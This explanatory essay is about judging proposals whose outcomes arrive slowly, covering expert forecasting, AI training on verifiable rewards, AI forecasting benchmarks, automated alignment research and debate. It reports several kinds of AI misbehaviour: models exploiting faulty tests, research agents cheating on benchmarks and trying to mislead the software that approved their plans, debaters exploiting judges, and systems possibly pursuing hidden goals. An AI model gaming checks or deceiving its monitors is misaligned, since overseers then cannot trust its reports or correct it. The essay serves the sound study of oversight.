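Many professionals meet the two conditions in only part of their work. Kahneman and Klein cite a review in which auditors, nurses and doctors showed skill at some tasks but little at others. An auditor might judge unpaid invoices well but signs of fraud badly. Professionals tend to get good feedback on their short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term ones is late, sparse and ambiguous. A minister who is good at predicting how parliament will vote on a reform might therefore be bad at predicting its effects.

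Confidence is a poor guide to which kind of judgement an expert is making. In the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidates. People's confidence often depends on whether the evidence fits together rather than on how good it is, so a well-written plan or several weak reports that repeat one another can be very convincing.

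Simple formulas often do better than experts when the available cues only weakly predict the outcome. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in 8. Much of their advantage comes from consistency, since a person may judge the same case differently on different days. But building a formula requires many similar cases with known outcomes, so formulas are little use for judging an option that is the first of its kind.

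### Kind and wicked learning environments

People can also learn the wrong lesson from prompt, clear feedback. In the early twentieth century, a doctor in New York became known for recognising typhoid fever at a very early stage. He felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would fall ill. His predictions were always right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself.

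Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, explain such errors by comparing the setting in which people learn with the setting in which they use what they learned. The two settings match in a *kind* environment, apart from random error, and differ systematically in a *wicked* one. The doctor learned only from patients he had touched, so his experience couldn't show him what would have happened to them if he hadn't touched them.

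In another of their examples, a manager hires only applicants who score above 10 on a test. The manager sees how well those people work, but never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. The manager can therefore learn little from past hires about someone who scored 6. Hiring another hundred people with high scores would not help, because the manager lacks information about people with low scores. Hogarth and colleagues put predictions beyond the range of past data in the same category.

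People often assume the two settings match. Even someone who knows that cases are missing may not know how to correct for them. In another hiring example, the chosen applicants get special treatment, such as excellent mentors, and the manager credits the test with their success. An overseer who gives their preferred plans the best staff and the most money could make the same mistake.

An overseer who approves only sensible-looking proposals from an AI system is much like the hiring manager. After a few years they may have an excellent record, but it will be weak evidence of how the strange proposals they turned down would have done. Trying one strange proposal may not help much either, because if it fails and the overseer then rejects all similar ones, they never find out whether the failure was typical.

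### Tetlock's political forecasters

Experts on politics and economics seldom make forecasts precise enough to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts that could be scored. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that his study gathered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that the experts rated how likely each of three outcomes was. They might be asked whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between.

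Most of the forecasts covered the next one, three or five years. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. For changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a simple forecast based on how often such outcomes had occurred before. Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex.

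Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, reject such a sweeping conclusion. The experts had done better than chance, and the main study had no data on forecasts beyond five years. But Tetlock had also asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for longer forecasts, which could be scored by 2022. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for changes to national borders, including secessions.

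Tetlock and colleagues used the *Brier score*, which is

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. These are the averages over all three periods:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
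| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists clearly beat the other forecasters, and over the longer periods they also beat simple baselines. Their 25-year forecasts scored about 0.05. Predicting no change everywhere would have scored about 0.12, because five of the 42 questions ended in a change. Forecasting the true rate of change for every country would have scored about 0.105, though nobody could have known that rate in advance. On borders, both groups beat the true-rate baseline, but the specialists did no better than the other forecasters.

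The nuclear specialists' forecasts were also almost as accurate 25 years ahead as five. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators on the study, measures accuracy as roughly how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that changed than to one that didn't. Guessing would score 50%. The nuclear specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25, while the other forecasters fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, accuracy fell from 86% to 75%.

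The commentator Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. For example, to build a nuclear bomb, a country needs certain materials and skills, and a strong enough reason to defy foreign pressure. Borders, however, change in many different ways, so knowing about one dispute may help little in understanding the next.

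This is weak evidence that experts can generally forecast 25 years ahead. Only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance, and they acknowledge that the specialists' success might be a fluke. The scores also depended on whether a single event happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, compared with 13% for the others. The specialists scored better because no war had broken out by 2007, and they would have scored worse if one had.

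Forecasters also tended to raise their estimates too little as the period grew longer. If a disaster has a 10% chance in each five-year period, the chance that it happens within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more gave estimates for longer periods that were lower than this formula implies. An overseer who makes the same mistake will underestimate the long-term danger of an option that carries a small risk every year.

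Training and selection can improve forecasts, at least over short periods. Tetlock and colleagues cite gains in accuracy of about 8–12% from training and 25–40% from picking the best forecasters. Much of this evidence comes from a 2011–2015 tournament whose questions mostly looked a month to a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Nobody knows whether the gains would be as large over 25 years.

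An overseer also needs a harder kind of forecast than most of these, because they have to predict what difference approving the option would make. Tetlock's experts only had to predict what would happen. Paul Poast, another commentator, similarly argues that policymakers would gain more from knowing what would raise or lower the chance of an Iranian bomb than from a single figure for that chance.

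### Research ideas before and after testing

Researchers can often test an idea within months, so they can compare early judgements with results. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports such a comparison for ideas about new ways to prompt language models. Human experts wrote some of the ideas, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (released in June 2024) generated the rest. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones.

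Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics, and each received a random idea on one of them without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced it. They spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers. The table gives average scores out of 10 before and after the experiments. Some changes appear off by 0.01 because of rounding.

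| | Human: before | Human: after | Change | AI: before | AI: after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas went from higher averages than the human ideas to lower ones, but with only 43 ideas, that reversal could be due to chance.

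Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting that would be. Afterwards, they saw that some methods barely beat simpler ones or cost too much to run. The AI ideas also tended to be less practical. Six of them involved having people assess the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the main finding.

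The human ideas mostly kept their scores on average, but the correlation between an idea's overall score before and after the experiments was only 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. These figures are imprecise because there were few ideas, and noise in the reviews makes any correlation look weaker. Still, using the early scores to choose which ideas to fund would probably have helped little.

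The study covers only ideas about prompting, which are cheap and quick to test. Of the 66 people who started, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. The final scores are also opinions, given by different reviewers. A paper can impress reviewers and still have no influence. Newer AI models may well produce better ideas, but that would not make reviewers better at picking the good ones. These reviewers were experts judging three-month projects in their own field, which should be much easier than judging a school reform.

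### Judging an option unlike any already tried

An overseer's experience is least useful for judging proposals unlike those already tried, because both intuition and formulas depend on similar past cases. In fields where options can be checked quickly, the overseer can soon gain the missing experience. A programmer who watches an unfamiliar method succeed or fail in a hundred programs will start to learn when to trust it, but a minister who sees one reform every five years won't get that practice.

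Experts can sometimes tell that a case is unfamiliar. Kahneman and Klein consider this a mark of real expertise. For example, a doctor may realise that a patient's symptoms fit no known pattern and start a careful search for the cause. But a proposal may resemble familiar ones and differ in a way the overseer doesn't notice.

One reply is that an overseer can judge the reasons for an option without having seen anything like it. An engineer can assess a new bridge design because steel behaves the same way in it as in other bridges. Strong chess players could see that a champion's move was good "when led through it", though they could not have found it themselves. The nuclear specialists' success also supports this. They can't have had much feedback on 25-year forecasts, so their skill probably came from understanding why countries build nuclear weapons. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that many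 states could build a bomb but powerful forces deterred them, and named South Asia and North Korea as the main worries.

How much an explanation helps people judge an option depends on how well they understand the mechanism. In chess, a player can follow each line of moves to a position they know how to judge. In medicine or policy, an explanation can be correct but leave out something important. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide, for example, had a plausible mechanism but increased deaths. The first reviewers of the research ideas could also read the reasoning behind each idea, but their scores still predicted very little.

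People may still disagree after discussing their reasons at length. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, asked specialists and skilled general forecasters to estimate threats to humanity's survival. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. Both groups had four months to discuss the subject and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views much.

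Examining the reasons given for an option is more useful for rejecting it than for approving it. One of the AI research ideas relied on a dataset that didn't exist, which a reviewer could have discovered in minutes. A single error like that can be enough to send a proposal back. Finding no errors is weaker evidence that the option is good, because the explanation may omit a harmful effect.

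## AI trained on quick checks and used where outcomes are slow

People often judge unfamiliar options badly, so an overseer might want an AI system to judge them instead. Developers teach AI systems many of their strongest skills with checks that take seconds, but no such check can show whether a school reform will work. It is still uncertain how far those skills carry over to fields where outcomes are slow.

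### How training on verifiable rewards works

The training starts with a language model that has already learned to predict text, and a set of problems with known answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, give the details of a small example, which used 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Each round had four steps:

1. The model wrote one solution to each of 1,024 problems and put its final answer in a box.
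2. A program compared the boxed answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't.
3. A second network, called the critic, estimated the reward the model could expect. The actual reward minus this estimate is the *advantage*.
4. The training software adjusted the model so that the words in solutions with a positive advantage became more likely, and those in solutions with a negative advantage less likely. A limit discouraged large changes in any one round.

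If the critic predicts that the model will solve a problem 30% of the time, a correct solution has an advantage of 0.7 and an incorrect one −0.3. Once the critic is accurate, the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves, because the advantage is zero. The whole run had 60 rounds and 61,440 graded solutions, and took 2.6 hours on eight processors.

Developers can train a model on problems with known answers without showing it how to solve them. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so the model gets full reward even when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning. For programming problems, developers use tests instead of known answers, and a model can learn to exploit faulty tests.

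Conversation has no correct answer to compare with, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict what people like. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard method. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to give each response a score *r* so that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B is

1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)).

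Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%. The reward model can score new responses almost instantly. It could score a plan for a school reform just as fast, but the score would only predict whether people would like the plan.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), Jason Wei proposes that AI is easier to train on tasks that are easier to verify, and that it will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. One of his examples of a task that is hard to verify is choosing a diet. Anyone can propose "Eat only bison and broccoli" in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. The table applies his five criteria to this diet and to a mathematics problem with a known answer.

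| Criterion | Mathematics problem | New diet |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes | Partly, since people weigh health against pleasure and cost differently |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | No, it takes years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Only with many volunteers |
| The check closely tracks quality (Wei calls this low noise) | Yes | No, because people's health varies for many other reasons |
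| Solutions can be ranked | Only as right or wrong, though scores can be averaged over many problems | Yes, for example by years of healthy life |

Suppose a developer trained a model on real diet trials, using the same 60 rounds. If each trial lasted two years, training would take 120 years, even if all the trials in a round ran at once. If each diet needed 1,600 volunteers, as in the earlier example of a drug with a small effect, a round of 1,024 diets would need about 1.6 million people.

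AI could still get better at choosing diets, even though this explains why nobody trains it that way. A model can learn about nutrition from published trials, and the reasoning skills it gains from training on mathematics may help it interpret them. Researchers can also make a task easier to verify by preparing a better check. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and that good test cases save a programmer from reading every line of code. For a diet, researchers could measure a surrogate outcome such as cholesterol, though, like any surrogate, it might miss an important effect.

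Wei's law is about how easy it is to train AI on a task directly. Wei expects AI to be much better at verifiable tasks than at others, which could be true even if AI also becomes better than people at tasks that are hard to verify.

His evidence also comes mostly from tasks that are easy to check. He notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet his first four criteria, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he says that a benchmark that didn't meet the criteria would struggle to become popular. These benchmarks therefore don't show how well AI would have done on tasks that are harder to check.

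### Swapping the prompts and the rewards

Yin and colleagues tested whether skills carry over by separately varying a model's training prompts and the source of its reward. The prompts were mathematics problems, questions from several academic subjects, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier, which compares the final answer with the correct one, or a reward model, which is never given a correct answer. Each run used 5,000 prompts and the same training method.

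The scores in the table are percentages. The first two score columns show the shares of mathematics and programming problems the model solved. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's open-ended responses to those of a comparison model.

| Prompts | Reward | Mathematics | Programming | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
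| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Several subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Several subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

A lot of skill carried over from one kind of task to another. Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the mathematics problems involved almost no programming. Training on chat raised mathematics scores nearly as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest competition problems, where the mathematics-trained model solved 14.3% and the chat-trained model solved 11.7%.

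Training with a verifier also improved open-ended responses, but much less than training on chat with a reward model. More of this training didn't seem to help. Other researchers trained a different model with a verifier on 46 times as many prompts, and it scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval. A verifier that checks only the final answer doesn't reward improvements to the rest of the response.

The model's programming score was as high with 1,000 chat prompts as with 5,000, so some of these gains may come from bringing out abilities it already had. If so, the results are weaker evidence about skills a model would have to learn from scratch. The models were also small, and each task ended after a single response.

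The main limitation for slow-outcome fields is that an AI judge graded the open-ended responses immediately. A second judge ranked the models in much the same order but gave the chat-trained model an AlpacaEval score of 21.9% instead of 61.2%, so the size of the improvement depends on the judge. Nobody acted on the responses, so the study provides little evidence about whether advice that a judge rates highly works out well years later. The same limitation applies to the business plans that investors liked.

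### AI forecasts and how far ahead they look

Forecasting provides better evidence because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. In ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI models estimate the probabilities of future events, so they can't have seen the answers in training. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and software generates others from data such as economic statistics and share prices.

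AI has improved quickly on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Lower scores are better. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI probably had.

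The comparison with people is uncertain. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned another round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI models were competing with a human baseline that had not been updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in separate tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters scored better than AI systems in four consecutive quarters to mid-2025, though the gap in one quarter could have been due to chance.

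Forecasters also see the current market price for each market question, and a model could do fairly well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. None had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the chance that some of so many would beat it by luck.

ForecastBench's database questions have horizons from a week to ten years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that those scored so far are mostly the ones with the shortest horizons. ForecastBench began in 2024, so by late 2026 it could not have scored any forecast more than about two and a half years ahead. The results are good evidence that AI can forecast near-term events well, but they don't show how well it would forecast the outcome of a reform that takes fifteen years.

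Developers can partly avoid the wait for outcomes by training a model to forecast events that have already happened but are more recent than its training data. They already know the answers, so they can grade its forecasts in seconds. But the age of the data limits how far ahead the model can practise forecasting. Practising ten-year forecasts would require data that stop ten years ago, and Carlsmith notes that training a separate model on older data would be much more expensive. Later information can also leak into the test, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cites this as a reason to doubt several claims that AI has beaten superforecasters on past questions.

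### How far can intelligence replace experience?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that slow real-world feedback will limit both AI's learning and its adoption. An AI system can play millions of games of chess against itself, but learning which drugs work requires trials on people, which take time and can cause harm. A self-driving car that works on quiet roads must still be tested gradually on harder ones, and organisations need years to work out where a new tool is reliable and to change how they use it.

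Dario Amodei accepts many of these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), including slow experiments, missing data, unpredictable systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. But he expects very capable AI to work around many of them over time, and guesses that it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. For example, he thinks clinical trials are slow partly because most new drugs barely work, so drugs that work much better would get through trials faster. He is less confident about economic growth in poor countries, where more depends on human decisions.

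In the earlier drug example, a drug with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations needed a trial with 3,200 patients that took 56 months, including two years of follow-up. A drug with twice the effect would need only 800 patients and 32 months. Doubling the effect again would cut the trial to 26 months, but no drug could bring it below 24 without a shorter follow-up. Amodei is right that a better drug can save a lot of time, but once almost all the remaining time is follow-up, only a good surrogate outcome can shorten the trial much further.

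How AI-designed drugs perform in patients would do more to settle the disagreement than high scores on quick checks, which both sides expect. The ten mid-sized trials completed by the end of 2023 were too few to show whether these drugs succeed more often, since it would take about 40 to distinguish a true success rate of 50% from the usual 29%. The total time from first human trial to approval would matter too. If AI produced many more candidates but each took as long as before to test, and about the same share failed, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

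Forecasts could provide a second test. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Parity on ForecastBench is consistent with that prediction. If AI clearly outperformed people on questions several years ahead, with both answering the same questions at the same time, that would be evidence against the prediction.

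Narayanan and Kapoor's two limits, slow adoption and the AI's abilities, are also hard to tell apart because firms keep switching to newer models while learning to use them. Researchers could follow firms that keep using the same model for several years. If these firms' results kept improving as they reorganised their work, slow adoption was holding them back. If most of the improvement came when firms switched to a better model, the AI's abilities were the tighter limit.

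### AI safety research

AI safety research includes questions that researchers can check quickly and others whose outcomes are slow to appear. Much of it concerns *alignment*, making AI systems behave as people intend. Carlsmith divides alignment research into *empirical* work, which researchers can test with experiments, and *conceptual* work, which neither experiments nor proofs can settle by the time someone has to judge it. The experiments on MONA, the training method that rewards approval, are empirical. Conceptual work includes identifying new ways an AI system could become dangerous and arguing that a particular system is safe overall.

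The distinction depends on how people can check the work rather than on how much original thinking it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual in this sense because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiments.

He is fairly optimistic that AI can take over empirical alignment research. It resembles biology or physics, and its experiments can often be much faster because they run on computers. He is more worried about conceptual work because, like philosophy, it is hard to judge. But he thinks automated experiments could help there too. For example, researchers could train an AI system without recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from other fields could use it to rediscover those results. A method that worked might also help people judge other research they don't fully understand.

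Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In the plan they criticise, AI systems help estimate the probability that the next, more capable system is pursuing a hidden goal, and developers use that estimate to decide whether to release that system. They argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the AI systems that help produce it is trying to deceive anyone.

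Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to cause serious harm and see what it does, so they have to use indirect measures, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply about its behaviour in the real world. Bowkis and colleagues think people's judgements about this are systematically flawed. If developers train AI on those judgements, its remaining errors will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

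Another reason is that many pieces of evidence may share a flaw. Suppose, with invented figures, that an overseer thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and ten studies then find no problem. Each study was certain to find no problem in a safe system and had a 50% chance of missing the danger in a dangerous one. If the studies' errors are independent, the probability that the system is dangerous falls to about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption, which would make them all miss the danger, the probability falls only to about 9%. AI researchers that are copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions.

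Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make such errors too. In physics, later experiments usually correct them. Here, an overly optimistic estimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake. The argument is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often such errors get past reviewers.

### Automated researchers on ten measurable failures

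*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI on the more measurable part of the field. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and revealing private information. For each kind, five AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small language model and used the scores to choose what to try next.

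Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved on each benchmark. For example, raising a score from 60% to 80% counted as half. They combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also did better than no extra training in almost every case when another AI system tested them in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements also appeared in models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the agents had done more than learn to pass particular tests. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement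 did not carry over.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 researchers experienced in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method. For all seven failures that people submitted ideas for, the best AI method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the AI because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. If 150 equally good methods had random errors in their scores, the best score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. But starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results.

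The experiment suggests that AI can already do useful alignment research when a good check exists. It doesn't resolve Bowkis and colleagues' main worry, because people had chosen the failures and made sure suitable benchmarks existed. The agents didn't have to discover an unknown danger or decide whether a system was safe enough to release. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks and conversations are only proxies for behaviour in use. They also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

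Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents had cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, and excluded those methods. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the software that approved their plans. The researchers found these cases partly by reading the agents' written reasoning, which might reveal less if an agent tried harder to hide what it was doing. Claude Opus 4.8 acted as researcher, code monitor and reviewer of suspected cheating, so it could have missed the same problem in all three roles.

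In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a test of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but the score may be too favourable because Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of test to choose among its attempts.

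Harder failures could slow this kind of research. Chen and colleagues point out that some may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many of these runs to observe them reliably. An agent that can now try dozens of methods in a weekend would then have to wait days for each result. Work on making AI more capable often gets faster feedback, so alignment research could fall behind even if AI is equally good at both.

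## Ways to judge an option before its outcome arrives

An overseer who can't wait for an outcome can sometimes measure a surrogate for it. Most other shortcuts rely on a judgement about the outcome by people, AI systems or traders, so they are only as reliable as that judgement.

### Breaking a proposal into claims

People can judge a plan before its outcome arrives by checking each of its claims separately. Suppose an AI system proposes that a ferry company open a new route. The plan depends on several claims, such as that the harbour is deep enough and that enough lorries will use the service. The company can give each claim to someone who knows how to check it, so nobody has to understand the whole plan. A diver can measure the harbour's depth in a day, but the company can only forecast the number of lorries until the route opens.

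The company then has to combine the answers. If each of the eight claims has a 95% chance of being true and the plan needs all of them, its chance of being sound is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, provided the errors are independent. Checking the claims one at a time doesn't show whether they are. If they aren't, the chance could be as low as 60% (when no two claims are ever false together) or as high as 95% (when all eight are always false together).

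Shared errors do more damage when several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In the earlier example, ten safety studies might all have relied on one false assumption, so the overseer had much less evidence than ten independent studies would have provided. Breaking up a proposal doesn't help people find claims they failed to list, either. If the plan also depends on no competitor opening the same route, nobody will check that claim unless someone lists it.

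### Debate between AI systems

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to find the claims that need checking. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI system judges which one is right.

Chess shows why debate might work. Whether White can force a win from some position depends on far more possible replies than a judge could read. But if two perfect players play on from that position, the judge only has to see who wins. In a debate, one side attacks the claim it thinks weakest, and the other defends it with smaller claims, until they reach one the judge can check directly. In theory, a judge who could alone check only solutions to NP problems could use perfect debaters to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is probably much larger than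 NP.

Real debaters are not perfect. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes later designs in which an honest debater needs only modest computing power, even against an opponent with far more. A harder problem is the *obfuscated argument*, a long, persuasive case with an error that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find. Newer designs are meant to reduce this risk.

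In experiments, debate has helped human judges somewhat. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a test using 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, one true in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, taking three turns each. The share of people choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which might be the false one.

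Guessing would have scored 50%, so people were still wrong fairly often after the debate. The study was designed so that about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this increase could easily be due to chance. The highest human accuracy, 65.3%, came from groups using a weighted vote.

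The evidence on AI judges is mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges given human-like profiles were right about 78.5% of COVID-19 claims after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people.

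Elasky and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their version of debate, one AI system answers a programming or logic problem and a critic agrees or disagrees. The critic helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge they tried, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique helped about as much as several rounds of argument. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

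That test, like all of these experiments, needs problems with known answers, but neither debater knows what a school reform will do in fifteen years. A debate may expose a flaw in the evidence, such as confounding, but it can't supply better data or make the outcome arrive sooner. Debaters trained to win may also learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, as happened in work cited by Carro and colleagues.

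### Scoring forecasts early

An overseer can catch some bad forecasts on the day they are made by checking whether they contradict each other. Suppose an AI system gives a 70% chance that a reform will raise graduation rates and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. The two probabilities add up to 120% instead of 100%, so at least one is wrong.

If the system were willing to bet at its forecasts of 70% and 50%, someone could sell it a ticket for 70p that pays £1 if rates rise, and another for 50p that pays £1 if they don't. The seller would collect £1.20 and pay out £1 whatever happened. The error also worsens the system's Brier score, where lower is better. The two forecasts score 0.34 in total if rates rise and 0.74 if they don't, and changing them to 60% and 40% lowers both totals by 0.02. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes a program that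 adjusts a model's forecasts by looking for guaranteed profits of this kind.

Consistency checks can be run immediately because they don't use the outcome, but for the same reason they test very little. One such check is whether the probabilities a system gives for a reform succeeding and failing add up to 100%. A system that gives 90% for success and 10% for failure passes even if the reform is almost certain to fail, and so does a system that answers 50% to every question.

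*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and two colleagues introduced in 2021, rewards forecasters for how closely they predict the median answer of another skilled group. If they expect that group to be looking for the truth, their best guess at its median should be close to their best guess at the truth. The organisers can score forecasters as soon as both groups have answered, even on questions that no outcome can settle, such as how many people would have died without a lockdown. In a test on questions that did have outcomes, people scored this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for being right.

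A group can still agree on a wrong answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, illustrates this with a puzzle. If a circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3, how many times does it turn? The right answer is four. Three seems obvious because the larger circle's edge is three times as long, but travelling around the circle adds a turn. The puzzle appeared in an American college entrance test in 1982, and its setter got it wrong. A forecaster who knows the right answer but is paid to match a group's median should say three if most of the group will.

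Qiu and colleagues use mutual prediction to identify experts instead. Someone who knows that the answer is four can probably guess that others will say three, but those others are unlikely to predict four. If Alice can predict Bob's answer and he can't predict hers, an observer who knows no geometry can infer that Alice knows more. This simple version assumes that both are honest and reason ideally from the same starting beliefs. If Alice is rewarded for being hard to predict, she can answer at random. A large and varied group makes such tricks harder, but the researchers are not convinced that it prevents them.

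Groups can also agree because they have read the same flawed study. When they disagree, the result of reciprocal scoring depends on which group the organisers choose as the target. In the earlier study of threats to humanity, a forecast that matched the specialists' estimates would not have matched those of the general forecasters.

### Testing forecasters on the past

A good record is better evidence than agreement, but a record of fifteen-year forecasts takes at least fifteen years to build. *Backtesting* avoids the wait by asking an AI system to make forecasts as of a past date about events whose outcomes are already known. This works only if the system knows nothing from after that date.

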